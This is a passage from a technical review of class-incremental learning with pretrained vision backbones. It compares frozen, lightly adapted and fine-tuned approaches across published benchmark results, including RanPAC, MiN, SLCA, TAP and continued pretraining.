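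Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse*, freeze each part of the backbone after the task that trained it and add a new block for the next one. They put about half of all classes in the first task so that the frozen base has general features. The results of Panos and colleagues suggest that a large first task matters when it trains a whole backbone, but not when it trains only FiLM layers in a pretrained one. Panos and colleagues also ran FACT, which was designed for a first batch with more than half the classes. It ended at 10.2% on CIFAR-100 with only ten classes in the first batch, so this score is weak evidence of how FACT performs under the conditions it was designed for.

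The choice of first classes matters surprisingly little. In a version of CIFAR-100 with fewer pictures, the frozen backbone scored 57.4%. Adapting FiLM layers on the first ten classes raised this to 66.1% when they were fish and aquatic mammals, 66.2% when they were furniture and electrical devices, and 67.9% when they were vehicles. A network learns little about trees or people from pictures of furniture, so much of the gain probably comes from adapting to CIFAR's tiny, blurred pictures.

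If so, the gain should shrink when later pictures are of a different kind. The domain-incremental tests of McDonnell and colleagues fit this. They compared RanPAC with and without adaptation on the first task:

| Dataset | What changes between tasks | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50 | Background | 94.2 | 96.1 | 33% |
| CDDB-Hard | Source of the images | 82.2 | 84.6 | 13% |
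| DomainNet | Photographs, sketches, paintings and others | 65.2 | 66.9 | 5% |

On CORe50, adaptation removed about as large a share of the errors as in the class-incremental tests on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars. On DomainNet it removed very few, and without the random layer it lowered accuracy slightly, from 55.2% to 54.8%. McDonnell and colleagues attribute this to each task coming from a different domain. The random layer, which is not trained, raised accuracy by ten points on the same data.

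Panos and colleagues had better results on DomainNet, where FiLM layers raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.0%. They used fewer classes and a weaker backbone, which left more room for improvement. They still consider the method unsuitable for a stream that starts with natural images and moves to pictures of numbers.

One way to predict, without labels, whether adaptation is worthwhile is to measure how far the new pictures lie from ImageNet pictures in the frozen feature space. Adaptation helped more on datasets farther from ImageNet. On four of these, including house numbers and letters, the adapted EfficientNet with about 4 million parameters beat a frozen ConvNeXt with 348 million. On CIFAR-100, which is close to ConvNeXt's pretraining data, the large frozen network won by 87.1% to 70.9%.

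### Adding small modules throughout the stream

McDonnell and colleagues left open whether added weights can keep training after the first task without catastrophic forgetting. The answer depends on what happens to the old modules when a new task arrives.

One design lets the changes pile up. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes an encoder in which every task adds a low-rank update to the pretrained weights:

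$$W^{(t)} = W^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{t} B_kA_k$$

$B_k$ and $A_k$ are thin matrices, so each update has few parameters. At rank 8, updating a 768-by-768 matrix takes 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824. The part of the head that belongs to an earlier task stays fixed, but at test time it receives features from the final encoder, which includes the updates from all later tasks, so its weights fit features that the encoder no longer produces. Prompts shared between tasks carry a similar risk, since training them on new pictures also changes what the network computes for old ones.

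*Miles* gives each task its own small sub-network, which reads the frozen backbone's intermediate features, and its own adapter, which turns the combined output into the final feature vector. The modules for old tasks never change, so the averages stored for those tasks' classes stay valid.

The frozen backbone also lets Miles imitate old classes without storing images. It draws artificial feature vectors using each old class's stored mean and variance, then trains the new adapter to push them away from the averages of the new classes. These vectors would misrepresent the old classes if the backbone had changed since the learner computed the statistics.

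The drawback is that the model grows with each task. With the layer sizes in the paper's example, each adapter has about 900,000 parameters, so after 95 tasks the adapters alone would be as large as a ViT-B/16. The backbone processes a test picture once, but the picture then goes through every task's modules. Miles picks the class with the smallest distance across all the modules, so it also needs a training penalty that keeps the distances on a common scale.

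A third design mixes the modules trained on different tasks. *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MiN, which trains small networks for each task between the blocks of a frozen ViT-B/16. These networks generate random noise with a learned mean and spread, meant to drown out features that confuse the classes. MiN adds a weighted sum of all the tasks' noise to the intermediate features, then updates a ridge-regression head with the current task's images.

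The ablation compares the same backbone and kind of head with and without the modules. With ten tasks, the modules raised final accuracy from 86.8% to 92.1% on CIFAR-100, from 53.7% to 64.3% on ImageNet-A and from 68.5% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R. They added about four points on the other three datasets. This is good evidence that changing the features can help even when the head is already strong.

MiN's statistics still become partly stale. The old noise networks stay fixed, but the mixture weights change with each task, while the head keeps totals computed with earlier mixtures. When Jiang and colleagues used only the newest task's noise, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 87.9% and nearly all of the gain disappeared, probably because the features of old classes then changed abruptly with every task.

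### Fine-tuning the whole backbone slowly

When each task has its own head, any forgetting comes from changes in the features. Galashov and colleagues used this setting to compare what fine-tuning gains with what it loses. These are their results in per cent for the ReLICv2 backbone on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks:

| Backbone | Accuracy just after each task | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
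| Frozen | 79.48 | 79.48 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned at the full rate | 87.93 | 75.57 | 13.73 |
| Updates scaled to a tenth | 85.97 | 83.31 | 2.96 |

Full-rate training improved each task by an average of 8.5 points when the network learned it, but training on later tasks then lowered performance by 12.4 points. Scaling the backbone's updates to a tenth kept 6.5 points of the improvement and reduced the later loss to 2.7 points. Most of the useful adaptation therefore needed much smaller changes than ordinary fine-tuning makes.

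The advantage nearly disappeared with 20 tasks. The slowly trained backbone ended at 86.74% and the frozen one at 86.16%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Forgetting had risen to 6.36%. Full-rate training ended at 77.97%.

The training objective also matters, and its effect depends on the learning rate. At the full rate with ten tasks, adding ReLICv2's self-supervised loss to the usual loss cut forgetting from 13.73% to 6.29% and raised final accuracy to 81.78%, above the frozen backbone's. At a tenth of the rate, adding it lowered final accuracy to 79.50%. The loss and the rate therefore have to be tuned together, which is difficult when later tasks are unknown.

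*Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) also finds that the backbone should change, but only within limits. In its ablation on CIFAR-100, training the backbone together with adapters gave higher accuracy than using adapters on a frozen backbone when a regularisation term limited how much the backbone changed. Without that term, training the backbone gave about the same accuracy as freezing it, or slightly better.

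In the class-incremental setting, a slowly changing backbone also needs a head that compares all classes. SLCA stores a mean and a covariance matrix for each class and uses them to realign its head after training. With ViT-B/16's 768 features, each matrix takes 2.4 megabytes, so the matrices for 200 classes take more memory than the backbone. They also go out of date as the backbone changes.

### Comparisons on the same backbone

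Jiang and colleagues ran several of these options on a ViT-B/16 with the same ImageNet-21K weights. ACIL is a ridge head on frozen features. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Method | What trains after the first task | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIL | Head only | 86.74 | 86.78 | 86.84 |
| RanPAC | Head only | 89.55 | 88.69 | 87.19 |
| L2P | Prompts and head | 79.19 | 73.93 | 61.83 |
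| MiN | Noise modules and head | 92.12 | 91.03 | 89.82 |
| SLCA | Whole backbone and head | 89.30 | 88.21 | 84.52 |

ACIL, the fully frozen method, is the only one that does not lose accuracy as the data is split into more tasks. RanPAC declines because it adapts the backbone only on the first task, which gets smaller with each further split. SLCA is 2.6 points ahead of ACIL with the fewest tasks and 2.3 points behind with the most. L2P loses the most accuracy, though its gradient-trained head may account for much of the loss. MiN stays ahead throughout, but its lead over ACIL shrinks from 5.4 points to 3.0.

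The dataset matters as much as the number of tasks. With 50 tasks on the bird dataset CUB, SLCA scored 62.51% and ACIL 86.87%. On ImageNet-R, where frozen features are weaker, SLCA scored 72.87% and ACIL 67.82%.

Even with a shared backbone, some methods may not have run at their best. McDonnell and colleagues report 92.2% for RanPAC on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, which matches MiN and is 2.6 points above RanPAC's score in this table. Against RanPAC's published results, MiN would lead by 2.5 points on ImageNet-A and 1.7 on ImageNet-R. These gaps are approximate because the splits or the pretrained weights may differ. Still, adapting on the first task alone seems to give most of MiN's gain over a frozen backbone in ten-task streams.

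*CIFNet* compares frozen ridge heads with methods that train the backbone. TagFex starts from pretrained weights and adds further feature extractors during the stream, while RMM-FOSTER starts from random weights. DS-AL and CIFNet keep a pretrained backbone frozen. These are final accuracies with ten classes per task:

| Method | Backbone | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
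| RMM-FOSTER | Trained from random weights | 57.12 | 66.10 | 58.87 |
| TagFex | Pretrained, then adapted | 69.30 | 73.32 | 52.53 |
| DS-AL | Pretrained, frozen | 67.43 | 88.82 | 83.62 |
| CIFNet | Pretrained, frozen | 59.57 | 81.04 | 77.53 |

The adapted backbone scored two points higher on CIFAR-100 but 15 and 31 points lower on the other two datasets. It also used 13 times as much energy as DS-AL on CIFAR-100 and 50 times as much on ImageNet-100.

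The two large gaps probably overstate the case for freezing. ImageNet-100 is part of ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet was probably trained on these images, though without their labels. On CORe50, TagFex ends below a method that had no pretraining, which suggests that TagFex's settings did not suit the data. The experimenters mostly kept each method's original settings, and a closed-form head has far fewer settings to get wrong.

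*CIFNet* describes a ResNet-18 throughout, but lists only 0.46 million parameters for the frozen methods on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.17 million on ImageNet-100. A backbone that small would leave more room for adaptation to help, and TagFex grew to 7.42 million parameters. Most of the other adapted methods started from random weights, so comparing them with the frozen methods mainly shows the value of pretraining.

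Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) make a more even comparison in *TAP*. They ran every method themselves on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with the same classes, task splits and class order. Their method, TAP, keeps both the image and the text encoder frozen. It combines a prediction based on each class's stored mean and covariance matrix with one based on text descriptions of the classes. The table shows final accuracy after ten tasks. The first two columns give the best of four simpler frozen methods and the best of four that adapt CLIP during the stream.

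| Dataset | Best simpler frozen method | Best adapted method | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 77.32 | 80.83 | 83.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.00 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| CUB | 77.68 | 81.53 | 82.76 |
| Aircraft | 57.16 | 60.76 | 64.63 |
| Cars | 87.35 | 90.77 | 91.31 |
| Food-101 | 88.58 | 89.06 | 89.73 |
| ObjectNet | 40.63 | 47.16 | 49.16 |
| SUN-397 | 79.15 | 80.41 | 81.67 |
| UCF-101 | 98.07 | 92.95 | 98.52 |

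Freezing beats adaptation on all nine datasets in this table, but adaptation would win on eight of them if TAP were left out. Which approach does better therefore depends on the quality of the frozen head. The comparison does not include a ridge head with a random layer, which was the strongest frozen head in many of the earlier tests.

Much of TAP's strength comes from how it estimates each class's covariance:

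$$\Sigma_c^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{shared}} + \alpha\,\Sigma_c + \lambda I$$

On ImageNet-R, using only each class's own matrix ($\alpha=1$) gave a final accuracy of 71.15%. Taking 90% from the shared matrix raised this to 81.27%, above the best adapted method, without using any text. The matrices can be blended because the encoder never changes, so statistics from different tasks describe the same feature space.

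TAP took 161 seconds to learn all ten tasks of ImageNet-R, while two of the adapted methods took 1,728 and 2,410 seconds on the same hardware. Tuning may have favoured TAP. Wang and colleagues tried 120 combinations of two of its settings on ImageNet-R and describe no such search for the other methods. They also used only one class order. Half-point leads, such as the one on Cars, are therefore weak evidence, but the four-point lead on Aircraft is harder to attribute to tuning or class order.

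The methods that adapt CLIP in this test change it only lightly, and none uses TAP's head. The results show that a better head can help more than these forms of adaptation. They do not show whether the same head would do even better on a backbone adapted to the first task.

### Continuing to pretrain

All of these methods start from a backbone that someone else trained once. The common way to bring it up to date is to retrain from scratch on the old and new data together, which discards the computation spent on the previous model. Galashov and colleagues want continual learning to take place during pretraining, and they tested whether updating the previous model works better than retraining from scratch.

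One study split ImageNet into two parts in two different ways. In one split, the first part had 100 classes and the second had the other 900. In the other, the first part had 398 classes of animals and the second had man-made objects. After pretraining a network on the first part, the study compared three ways to learn the second. One trains a new network on both parts. Warm-starting continues training the existing network on both parts, while continual fine-tuning continues training it on the second part only.

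For the same amount of further training, warm-starting always beat a new network on ImageNet's test images, though the gap narrowed as training increased. Continual fine-tuning always did worst of the three because it forgot the first part.

They then fine-tuned copies of each network on small tasks of 1,000 pictures each. After the move from animals to objects, the continually fine-tuned network quickly learned to recognise scenes, which are closer to objects, but got worse at recognising cat and dog breeds. The warm-started network did slightly worse on scenes but kept its accuracy on the breeds.

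Supervised updates worked better than self-supervised ones when computation was limited. With more training, the supervised updates made the features less useful for the small tasks, while self-supervised updates kept improving the features.

These results support updating the backbone when the old data is still available. The learner can then also recompute the outdated class averages with the new backbone, which takes only another pass over the images. A learner that has to discard its data can neither update the backbone on old data nor recompute the averages, and in that setting continued pretraining brought back the forgetting that a frozen backbone prevents.

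More pretraining did not help on every task. On medical and satellite images, and on tasks such as judging positions and distances, all the strategies performed about equally. Neither half of ImageNet contains much that resembles these tasks, so the order in which a network learns the halves makes little difference. Improving on these tasks would probably require new pretraining data that includes similar images.

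The experiments also cover only one update. Over many updates, the share of old data in the mix would keep growing, and Galashov and colleagues expect that a learner would then need to adjust how often it revisits old and new images. They regard updating representations efficiently as an open problem.
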